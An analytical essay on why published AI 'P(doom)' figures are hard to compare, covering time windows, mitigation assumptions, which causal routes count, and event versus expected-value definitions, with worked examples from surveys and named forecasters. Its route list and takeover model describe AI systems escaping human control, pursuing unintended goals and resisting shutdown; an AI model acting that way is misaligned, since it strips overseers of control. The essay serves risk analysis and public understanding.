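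The slow scenario may also be a poor baseline. Its 2025 wording included robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030. One reader of titotal's post put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario's capabilities by then at well under 1 in 1,000. That seems much too confident, but the complaint has some merit for robots. A forecaster who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes has no scenario that fits, and could reasonably put the risk by 2030 below 0.08%.

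### Higher estimates without greater pessimism

People may have good reason to raise their short-term estimates even if they consider AGI just as dangerous as they did two years ago. For example, a forecaster might always have put the risk of extinction soon after AGI arrives at 20%, and the risk without AGI at zero. In 2024 the forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, but after two years of faster progress than expected, that estimate is now 50%.

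| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years | 20% | 50% |
| Extinction within ten years | 4% | 10% |
| AGI by 2100 | 90% | 95% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 18% | 19% |

The ten-year figure has more than doubled, while the figure for 2100 has risen by one point. A newspaper that reported only the ten-year figure would make it seem that the forecaster had become much more afraid of AGI, when only the expected date has changed.

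Some evidence suggests that forecasters have revised their expectations of AI in this way. In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a 2025 forecast of how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The two groups' medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

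A forecaster's estimate of the risk within ten years can rise without any new information, because the ten-year window moves. For an estimate made in 2024, the window ends in 2034, and for one made in 2026, it ends in 2036. If a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2050 and considers every year in that range equally likely, the chance of its arriving within ten years was 20% in 2024 and is 30% in 2026. If the forecaster also puts the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives at 20%, the ten-year risk rises from 4% to 6%.

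When a statement contains no number, it is even harder to tell why someone's view has changed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano may expect dangerous systems sooner than he did before, think they will be harder to control, or both.

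The expected date of AGI can also affect the estimated risk if it arrives. If the LEAP forecasters are right that rapid progress leaves too little time to adapt, someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2032 should also raise their estimate of that risk. In the example, raising it from 20% to 25% would bring the ten-year figure to 12.5% instead of 10%. The earlier date alone would account for 6 points of the 8.5-point increase since 2024, and the belief that an earlier AGI is more dangerous would account for the other 2.5.

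## Does the figure assume that people will try to prevent the disaster?

Forecasters who agree about when AGI will arrive can still disagree about what people will do in the meantime. A business-as-usual estimate leaves out any special effort to prevent the disaster, so it can be far higher than the same person's all-things-considered estimate. The all-things-considered estimate is an average of the risk with a serious effort and the risk without one, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each case is. Here are two invented forecasters:

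| Forecaster | Risk without a serious effort | Risk with one | Chance of a serious effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 30% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| Emil | 11% | 9% | 50% | 10% |

Dana and Emil have the same overall estimate, but Dana thinks a serious effort would lower the risk by 25 percentage points, while Emil thinks it would lower it by two. If a newspaper printed Dana's business-as-usual figure (30%) next to Emil's overall figure (10%), readers would wrongly conclude that the two disagree about the overall risk.

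### Ord's two bullets

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. Unaligned AI accounts for most of his estimate, at one in ten. He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each.

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that his one-in-six estimate assumes people will respond to the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thinks people will probably remove one of them, and could remove basically both if they really tried.

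Ord expects a response because he thinks AI and engineered pathogens, his two largest risks, will give warnings as they mature, including near misses and signs of their power that nobody can ignore. His allowance for human effort therefore depends on how he expects the danger to unfold. A forecaster who expects the first serious AI failure to leave no chance to respond has much less reason to halve the business-as-usual figure.

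Ord breaks his 10% for AI into two steps. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that they will stay in charge of their future if they do. The remaining 20% risk therefore already takes into account the precautions he expects.

Ord gave a business-as-usual figure only for the total risk, one in three, but that total implies limits for AI. If the risks are independent and only the one from AI rises, it has to reach 28% to produce that total. If all the risks rise in proportion, AI's is about 20%. If only the other risks rise, AI's stays at 10%. Anyone comparing Ord with a person who assumes business as usual has to choose a figure between 10% and 28%, and lists usually give the lowest, 10%.

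Ord made the all-things-considered estimate his main one partly because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that people's efforts stay at today's level or that they continue on today's trend. If spending on AI safety grows by 10% a year, it will be 17 times as high in 30 years. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his main estimate at least has the ordinary meaning of a probability, the best guess of the chance that something happens.

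He also dates a catastrophe to the moment when people can no longer prevent it, rather than when they die. For an asteroid strike, that would be the last day a mission to deflect the asteroid could still have succeeded. A catastrophe could therefore be counted in a given century even if everyone was still alive when that century ended.

### The same risks with and without mitigations

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked the same experts about both assumptions. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 79% of whom completed all three.

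The study divides the dangers of AI into 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, business as usual, organizations and governments continue existing practices without adding AI-specific mitigations. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

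Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. The table gives those five and two others that fell below 10%:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
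| Environmental harm | – | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 7% |

(A dash marks a figure that the main text of the study doesn't give.)

Mitigations cut several of the largest risks by roughly half, which resembles Ord's step from one in three to one in six. But Ord's lower figure includes the effort he expects, whereas the experts were told to suppose that the effort happens. Nobody asked them how likely it is, so neither column gives their overall probability. An expert who gave the two figures for dangerous capabilities and considered mitigations 40% likely would have an overall probability of 17.7% (0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 21.5%).

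The experts may also have imagined different mitigations. Saeri and colleagues described each scenario in one sentence because more detail, such as a percentage of GDP, might have tied the answers to a number that even specialists couldn't interpret in practical terms. One expert could have pictured better testing before release and another an international treaty. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore a better guide to whether experts think prevention would help than to what any particular policy would achieve.

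These figures are not probabilities of doom, because a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.35%, but the XPT's definition required more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consists of specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

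The probabilities for the 24 risks can't be added up either. If each risk had a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be 71%. If the same few disasters accounted for all of them, it could be as low as 5%. The experts didn't estimate this combined probability, and many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

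### A clause about unimpeded companies

Adding one sentence can also turn an all-things-considered question into a conditional one. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before and after the event, audience members answered AI Impacts' general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people who responded both times.

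Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean, calculated from range midpoints, was 50.5%. AI researchers who were asked the original question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. These figures alone don't establish that the new clause caused the difference, though it could have, since people who trust governments to step in should give a higher figure when told that governments won't.

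The clause was only one of several differences between the two surveys, though. The Harvard respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. They picked one of seven ranges, while the researchers typed a number. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. Kestin and Soares list all of these as possible explanations, and no analysis of the answers could determine how much each one mattered.

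Arithmetic limits how much the clause could explain. Suppose a person's overall estimate is 16.2% and they think outside intervention would remove the danger completely. The clause alone would raise their estimate to 50.5% only if they gave companies a 32% chance of proceeding unimpeded (16.2 ÷ 50.5). If they thought intervention would leave some danger, that chance would have to be even lower. Some researchers may have had that much confidence in governments in 2023, but it seems a lot to assume of the average researcher.

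After the event, the median answer rose to the 60–80% range and the mean to 56.9%. This comparison can't show the clause's effect either, because the question contained it both times. The organisers could have measured that effect by asking a random half of the audience the same question without the clause.

Even with that experiment, the clause wouldn't produce a pure business-as-usual estimate, because it excludes outside intervention but doesn't specify what the companies themselves do. A respondent could assume a great deal of voluntary safety work or none.

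### Warnings that work

An all-things-considered forecast of disaster becomes false if it leads people to take effective action. In the interview, Ord acknowledged that it is hard to define an estimate that depends on whether people follow the forecaster's advice.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for the effort that the forecast itself will prompt. Suppose that the risk is 30% if nobody worries, and that each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough effort to lower the risk by two points. A forecast of 10% then lowers the risk by 20 points, to 10%, and is correct. A forecast of 5% would be too low, because it would leave the risk at 20%.

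But governments may ignore a danger until it looks serious enough. If they do nothing about any forecast below 20%, and otherwise cut the risk from 30% to 5%, no published figure can be right. Any forecast below 20% leaves the risk at 30%, and any higher forecast brings it down to 5%. (A forecaster who told nobody could still be right, and so could one whom nobody heeds, which probably covers most people's P(doom).)

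The ozone hole was a feared disaster that people dealt with. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, recalls worrying about it when he was young, and says that the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, largely solved the problem. He also recalls the "population bomb", the fear in the 1970s and 1980s that population growth would end in calamity. Urbanization, birth control and better food production mostly prevented that. But the warnings weren't why people moved to cities, so some of those who predicted disaster were wrong about where existing trends led. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave only one number can always claim that the warning worked. That claim is easier to check if the forecaster also gave a business-as-usual estimate.

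For the same reason, a low all-things-considered figure does not justify doing nothing. Dana's 10% is low because she expects a serious effort. If a government cancelled that effort because of her figure, the risk would rise to 30%. The same reasoning applies to fire safety. Nielsen notes in *Which Future?* (2026) that as of 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on it, including materials, surveillance and compliance with fire codes. An American's low chance of dying in a fire reflects that spending, so it is not evidence that the spending is unnecessary.

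Ord suggested that one in three might be the better headline figure because it shows how much risk people could remove if they really tried. In the table of invented forecasters, Dana thinks people could remove 25 percentage points of risk, and Emil thinks they could remove two. A government deciding whether to act needs to know which of them is right, and it can't learn that from the 10% estimate they share.

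### Does one number treat the future as fixed?

Nielsen takes the risk from superintelligence very seriously, but he calls the idea of a probability of doom "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on people's choices. Those choices can make doom almost inevitable within decades or extremely unlikely, and the task is to find out which choices lead to which outcome. He became frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions didn't affect the outcome.

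In *Which Future?*, Nielsen extends this to technology in general. He argues that there are so many possible technologies that humanity will never invent most of them, and he rejects the view that people will discover technologies in a more or less inevitable order. In his view, how vulnerable the world becomes therefore depends on the ideas and institutions that guide the search for new technologies.

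A probability doesn't treat the future as fixed. Dana's 10% includes her uncertainty about what governments will choose, and an outsider with no influence can use that figure to plan. But when the chief executive of an AI company makes an estimate, part of it is a prediction of their own behaviour, which doesn't help them decide how to behave. Nielsen's criticism is strongest here, because the people whose estimates attract the most attention often have the most influence over the result.

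Forecasts conditional on policies avoid the problem. An interviewer can ask an executive or a minister how likely disaster is if governments require independent testing of AI systems, and how likely it is if they don't, instead of asking for one number. This presents the policy as a choice, and the difference between the answers shows how much the person thinks the policy matters.

These forecasts can mislead, as can LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, because the condition that forecasters are told to assume may also be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose that AI is equally likely to prove very dangerous or only mildly dangerous, and that a treaty would halve the risk of disaster in either case, from 40% to 20% or from 10% to 5%. Governments sign it 90% of the time if the danger is great, because accidents frighten them, and 10% of the time if it is mild. The risk of disaster is then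 18.5% in the futures with a treaty and 13% in those without one, so the treaty can look harmful even though it halves the risk at either level of danger. It would be better to ask forecasters to assume that governments sign for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI turns out to be. The answers would then be 12.5% with the treaty and 25% without it.

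## Which causes count towards the figure?

Forecasters who expect the same efforts at prevention may still count different disasters. In September 2026 Axios called doom "a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe", from people turning AI into a weapon to AI systems slipping out of human control. A P(doom) can include at least five causal routes:

- AI systems escape human control. They pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can't switch them off.
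- People use AI to build weapons, such as a new pathogen. The AI does what they ask.
- AI starts a war, makes one worse, or gives states a reason to fight.
- A government, company or small group seizes power with AI that obeys it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could cheaply neutralize everyone else's defences.
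- People gradually lose influence because companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI. Jan Kulveit and co-authors described this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It requires neither a hostile system nor a moment of takeover.

Common wordings include some of these routes and exclude others. The table gives a natural reading of four such wordings: ESPAI's general question, its variant about an inability to control AI, "AI takeover", and LEAP's global catastrophe.

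| Route | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | The same, through inability to control AI | AI takeover | AI directly causes over 10% of humanity to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with mass death |
| Weapons | Yes, if severe enough | No | No | Unclear |
| War | Unclear | Only if AI escapes control | Only if AI ends up in charge | Unclear |
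| Seizure of power by people | Unclear | No | No | Only with mass death |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, if severe enough | Probably | Unclear | Only with mass death |

The general question leaves unclear whether a seizure of power counts, because a few humans would still be in charge. The answer depends on whether "humanity" means the species or most of its members. Writers also use "takeover" differently, so it may or may not include a gradual loss of power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) counts gradual loss as a takeover even if people give up their decisions voluntarily to save money or keep up with competitors.

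A narrower wording can exclude most of the harm people cause with AI on purpose. One of the two questions in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of AI risk researchers covered only AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended, so it excluded, for example, a terrorist attack in which the AI does what the terrorist intended.

### Amodei's 10% to 25%

Dario Amodei's estimate includes several of these causes. In July 2023, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). By October, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according to Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). That range included both failures of the model itself and harm done by people, organisations and states. In 2025 he gave 25%, the top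 of that range, but didn't list the causes again.

Amodei has also described the routes as differing in scale. He wrote that AI might become capable of producing biological weapons that threaten millions, or of "autonomous misbehavior" that in extreme cases threatens humanity itself. His essay of early 2026 warned of a major attack with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An attack that killed five million people would be far below the 10% threshold in most forecasting questions, and it might or might not be catastrophic on the scale of civilization.

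Amodei's essay doesn't break the 25% down by route. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted Amodei's warning that nothing in it was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei wrote of "autonomy" where he could have said "AI takeover".

Lists of estimates don't always show that a figure combines several causes. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* with a warning that people define the term differently. In a 2024 version, PauseAI noted that the figure for Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover". It also noted that Geoffrey Hinton's figure covered only extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated, but it included no note for Amodei's.

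Comparing estimates without knowing which causes they count could be misleading. If Amodei's 25% consisted of 10 percentage points for takeover and 15 for what people might do with AI, someone who gave 15% for takeover alone would look less worried than Amodei, despite being more worried about takeover.

### A model with only one kind of doom

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, fit Amodei's range to a model of takeover. It divides the path to doom into four steps, each with its own probability:

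- *p*₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within the chosen period.
- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions, given that it arrives.
- *p*₃: its goals are incompatible with human flourishing from the start, given a takeover.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when circumstances change or its actions turn out to have lethal side effects.

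Doom means extinction or permanent disempowerment. It can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Addition works here because the two terms cover futures that don't overlap. Growiec and Prettner then choose values that roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates, and stress that the values are their own illustrations, not those people's views. Three of their rows end up fairly close together:

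| Published estimate | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | P(doom) in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 10–25% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.8% |
| Elon Musk, 10–20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.2% |

In the row for Amodei, AI probably never takes over, but a takeover would have a 65% chance of ending in doom. In the row for Musk, AI probably does take over and would probably treat people well. A forecaster who held the first view would want to prevent a takeover, while one who held the second might welcome it.

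Growiec and Prettner assume in their model that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. They acknowledge that this omits accidents and deliberate misuse, and conclude that the total risk is higher than their analysis allows for. But the omission also matters when they fit the model to Amodei's range, which already includes misuse. If half of the 19.5% came from misuse and other human actions, takeover would account for 9.75%. With the other values unchanged, *p*₂ would have to fall from 0.3 to 0.15.

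### What counts as caused by AI?

Many definitions require only that AI "cause" the disaster, without specifying how. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines P(doom) as the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Applying this definition requires a rule for how much AI must contribute to a disaster before the disaster counts.

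Suppose four biologists want to release a lethal virus. An AI model helps them redesign it and correct the laboratory steps they kept failing at. They release the virus, and 900 million people die. Was this an AI catastrophe?

If biologists used AI to design a virus, then made and released it, the resulting pandemic might or might not count towards the figure. It probably wouldn't count under the rule "directly caused by AI", since people chose to make and release the virus, though someone could reply that the AI designed it. It would count under the rule "AI-related", and might still count if the biologists had used AI only to translate a manual.

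If the rule is "would not have happened without AI", the answer depends on what the biologists could have done alone. Suppose they had a 50% chance of success with the AI's help and would have had a 5% chance without it. Assuming that the help never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, the probability that this pandemic needed AI is

(50% − 5%) ÷ 50% = 90%.

If the attackers were skilled enough to have had a 40% chance alone, the same calculation gives only 20%. This rule comes closest to measuring the difference AI made but is the hardest to apply, because even a complete record of the attack wouldn't show what would have happened without AI.

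AI can directly cause a catastrophe without being necessary for it, or be necessary without directly causing it. If an AI system launched missiles minutes before generals would have launched them anyway, it would have directly caused a war that would have happened without it. Or a government that fears the military advantage Amadori and colleagues describe might bomb a rival's data centres and start a nuclear war. No AI system would have attacked anyone, but the war wouldn't have happened without AI. The containment rule therefore doesn't determine which of these two kinds of event should be more probable.

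### AI's share of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used two of these phrases for the same forecasts when it reported the 2026 LEAP results. It described the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in the introduction and "AI-related" in the results. A reader who relies on the second phrase could assume the forecasts cover the biologists' pandemic, when the forecasters may have excluded it.

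The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the experts' medians by 2100 were 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. To avoid the problems of dividing one group median by another, the Institute calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and took the median of those ratios. For the experts, it was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

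These shares also suggest that the experts think faster progress adds danger from AI and leaves the danger from other causes about the same. Under slow progress, their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2%. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, and other causes account for 4.7 points. Under rapid progress, other causes account for 5 points (15 − 10). This comparison is rough, because medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total.

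Forecasters disagreed about whether the risk not attributed to AI is separate from it. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Others rejected this and treated the main dangers outside AI as substantial risks in their own right.

Part of this dispute is about facts, such as how much AI would help someone who wanted to make a pathogen, and the rest is about which disasters to attribute to AI. Armies and laboratories will probably use AI for most things by 2100, so a rule that counts any involvement would push AI's share of the risk towards 100% even if AI made nothing more dangerous. Every modern war involves electricity, but nobody would call a nuclear war an electricity-related catastrophe. The entanglement argument therefore requires evidence that AI makes the other disasters more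 likely, not just that it is involved in them.

A share also leaves out disasters that AI prevents. For example, the risk of a global catastrophe this century might be 8% without AI. If AI removes 3 points of that, perhaps by detecting outbreaks early, and adds 10 points of its own, the total is 15%. AI's share is then two-thirds, as in the rapid scenario, but AI has raised the total by only 7 points. Someone deciding whether the world would be safer without AI needs this net increase rather than the 10 points AI adds.

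### Why the routes can't simply be added

Asking about each route separately would remove some of this ambiguity, but the answers can't simply be added to get a total. In MIT's Delphi study, the 18 largest risks each have an estimate of 10% or more, so adding them would give at least 180%.

Overlap is one reason. An AI system that escaped control might kill people with an engineered virus, and a forecaster could count that future under both loss of control and weapons. If loss of control (A) has a probability of 10%, an AI-designed pandemic (B) 8%, and the two together 3%, then

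P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 10% + 8% − 3% = 15%.

One disaster can also pre-empt another. Suppose a forecaster, like those at Samotsvety, estimates a 25% chance of a takeover if no other catastrophe comes first, and a 20% chance of a devastating war if no takeover comes first. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 40%, not the 45% you get by adding the two estimates.

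People can use AI to seize power only if it obeys them, which rules out an AI that has escaped their control. Amadori and colleagues write that believers in the dominance doctrine disagree with those who expect extinction because the doctrine's believers assume that the builders of superintelligence can keep it under control.

For a single superintelligent system, the probabilities of takeover by the AI and by its developer can therefore be added, but lowering one may raise the other. For example, a system might have a 60% chance of obeying its developer, who would then seize power 20% of the time. If it doesn't obey, it takes over half the time. The risk is 12% from the developer and 20% from the system, or 32% in all. If better alignment research raises the chance of obedience to 80%, the risk from the system falls by 10 points, to 10%, but the risk from the developer rises to 16%, so the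 total falls by only 6 points. A forecaster who counts only AI takeover would miss the increased risk from the developer.

### Which routes have their own estimates?

Researchers have collected separate figures for some routes, though rarely for the same outcome. ESPAI has a question about loss of control but no matching one about weapons, war or seizure of power. The Delphi study has separate figures for weapons and cyberattacks, for power centralization and for misalignment, but they aren't probabilities of doom. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks broad classes of risk into more detailed causal pathways so that people can assess each stage. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four steps in their model.

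One LEAP question bears on the loss of political power. It covers how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies as authoritarian, currently only China and Russia. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040, but in the rapid scenario gives a roughly 25% chance that it reaches four or more. Those who expected higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

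The estimate would count an ordinary military coup that turned one of these countries authoritarian, so it doesn't measure the chance of a small group seizing power with AI. A company could also gain control over an elected government without changing the country's classification. Authoritarian governments can fall, so even a correct forecast for 2040 wouldn't show how likely the loss of power is to be permanent.

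## Is doom an event or a share of future value lost?

A stated P(doom) is normally the probability of an outcome bad enough to count as doom. But futures can be bad to different degrees, so a forecaster could instead estimate what share of the future's value humanity will lose on average. Which of two people looks more worried can depend on the measure used.

Let *L* be the share of the future's possible value that humanity loses, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). A threshold probability is the chance that the loss reaches some level *t*:

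P(*L* ≥ *t*).

To get the expected value lost, the forecaster multiplies the loss in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

E(*L*) = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

Suppose forecaster A gives a 10% chance of losing all future value and no chance of a smaller loss. Forecaster B gives a 2% chance of extinction and a 40% chance of losing half of future value.

| Measure | A | B |
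|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 10% | 42% |
| Expected value lost | 10% | 22% |

If doom means losing nearly everything, A's estimate is five times B's, but if it means the expected loss of future value, B's estimate is more than twice A's.

The expected loss is also the average of the threshold probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1. B's probability is 42% for every threshold up to one half and 2% for every threshold above it, which averages 22%. A single P(doom) is the probability at one threshold, and it only loosely constrains the probabilities at the others. Someone who gives a 10% chance of losing at least 90% of future value has an expected loss of 9% if those futures lose exactly 90% and all others lose nothing, but almost 91% if those futures lose everything and all others lose just under 90%.

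Some futures may be worse than extinction, for example because they contain astronomical suffering, and their *L* is then greater than 1. If a future is as bad as the best one is good, its *L* is 2, so a 5% chance of it adds 10 percentage points to the expected loss but only 5 to the probability of doom.

### When the choice makes no difference

If every likely future is either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, the probability of doom is the same wherever the threshold between them is set, and it roughly equals the expected share of value lost. Forecaster A sees the future this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, calls this assumption Dichotomy. The essay quotes Bostrom's own remark that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

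One argument for Dichotomy is that any sufficiently good civilization will keep improving until it is close to the best possible one. The essay replies that people might never find out what is valuable, or might find out and not care. Different groups may also divide up space and use their shares very differently. If one group does something wonderful with 30% of the galaxies and the others waste theirs, the future has about 30% of its possible value. This seems plausible enough that anyone who assumes Dichotomy should say so.

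Without Dichotomy, a policy can lower P(doom) and still make the future worse on average. In an example from the essay, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript 0 for a world without the government and 1 for a world with it. Then

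change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

If *K*₀ is 1, the first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05, so the government causes a net loss of 4% of the future's value. A P(doom) that counts only near-total losses reflects the gain but not the loss.

### A loss compared with what?

A share of value lost has to be measured against a baseline. Bostrom uses humanity's potential, and short of extinction he counts only a "permanent and drastic" loss of it. He didn't put a number on "drastic", and people who use his definition disagree widely about how much loss qualifies. Rob Bensinger, whose survey of researchers asked about lost value, would count losing 10% of the reachable galaxies as drastic. Ord has written that in any existential catastrophe "very little remains" of humanity's potential. Forecaster B should answer 42% on Bensinger's reading and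 2% on Ord's.

Permanence is another difficulty. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has a 5% chance of ever escaping. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, point out that Bostrom's definition doesn't settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. It is the kind of event people should try to prevent, but if humanity escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

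If a regime takes over and humanity has a 5% chance of escaping it, the takeover greatly reduces the expected value of the future. If that value was 60 units before the takeover, and a future under the regime is worth nothing, it is 3 units afterwards (5% of 60). The takeover is a catastrophe whatever happens next. If the chance of escape later disappears, the remaining 3 units are lost in a second catastrophe. If humanity escapes, the expected value rises from 3 back to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story.

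On this definition, a probability of existential catastrophe includes disasters from which humanity recovers. A forecaster who gives the takeover a 20% chance should report 20%, although the chance that humanity never escapes is only 19%.

The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the definition more exact by using extinction as the yardstick. With *V* for the value of the future, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

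E(*V*) − E(*V* after *C*) > *α* × [E(*V*) − E(*V* after immediate, painless extinction)].

Greaves suggests setting *α*, the "large fraction", at 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She also considers keeping Bostrom's word "potential" and defining it as the value of the best future still possible. But under that definition, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact, because the best future would still be possible.

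Whether an AI takeover counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on whether the loss is measured against the best possible future or the one now expected. Suppose someone expects humanity's future to be worth 20% of the best possible one, and a takeover would permanently reduce this to 10%. Humanity would then fall 90% short of the best possible future but lose only half the value expected before the takeover. With *α* at 90%, the takeover wouldn't be an existential catastrophe on the expected-value definition. As Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, measuring against the best possible future also has the odd consequence that merely failing to bring about something wonderful counts as a catastrophe.

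### Identical forecasts, different values

Even when people agree on a baseline, they need a theory of value to say how much value a given future loses. Frida and Gustav, two invented forecasters, both give a 5% chance to extinction, 30% to a future in which AI systems take the galaxies and leave humans comfortable in the Solar System, and 65% to a future that loses nothing.

Frida measures the value of a future by the total wellbeing in it, and thinks the AI systems would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) note in *No Easy Eutopia* that on such a view, a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times as valuable as a future confined to the Solar System. So for Frida, the comfortable future loses practically all of the possible value. Gustav thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be, and that the comfortable one falls only 10% short of it.

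| | Frida | Gustav |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 90% | 35% | 5% |
| Expected value lost | 35% | 8% |

Frida and Gustav agree about the probability of every event, so no research on AI could reconcile their figures of 35% and 5%. A reader who saw only those figures would probably assume they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

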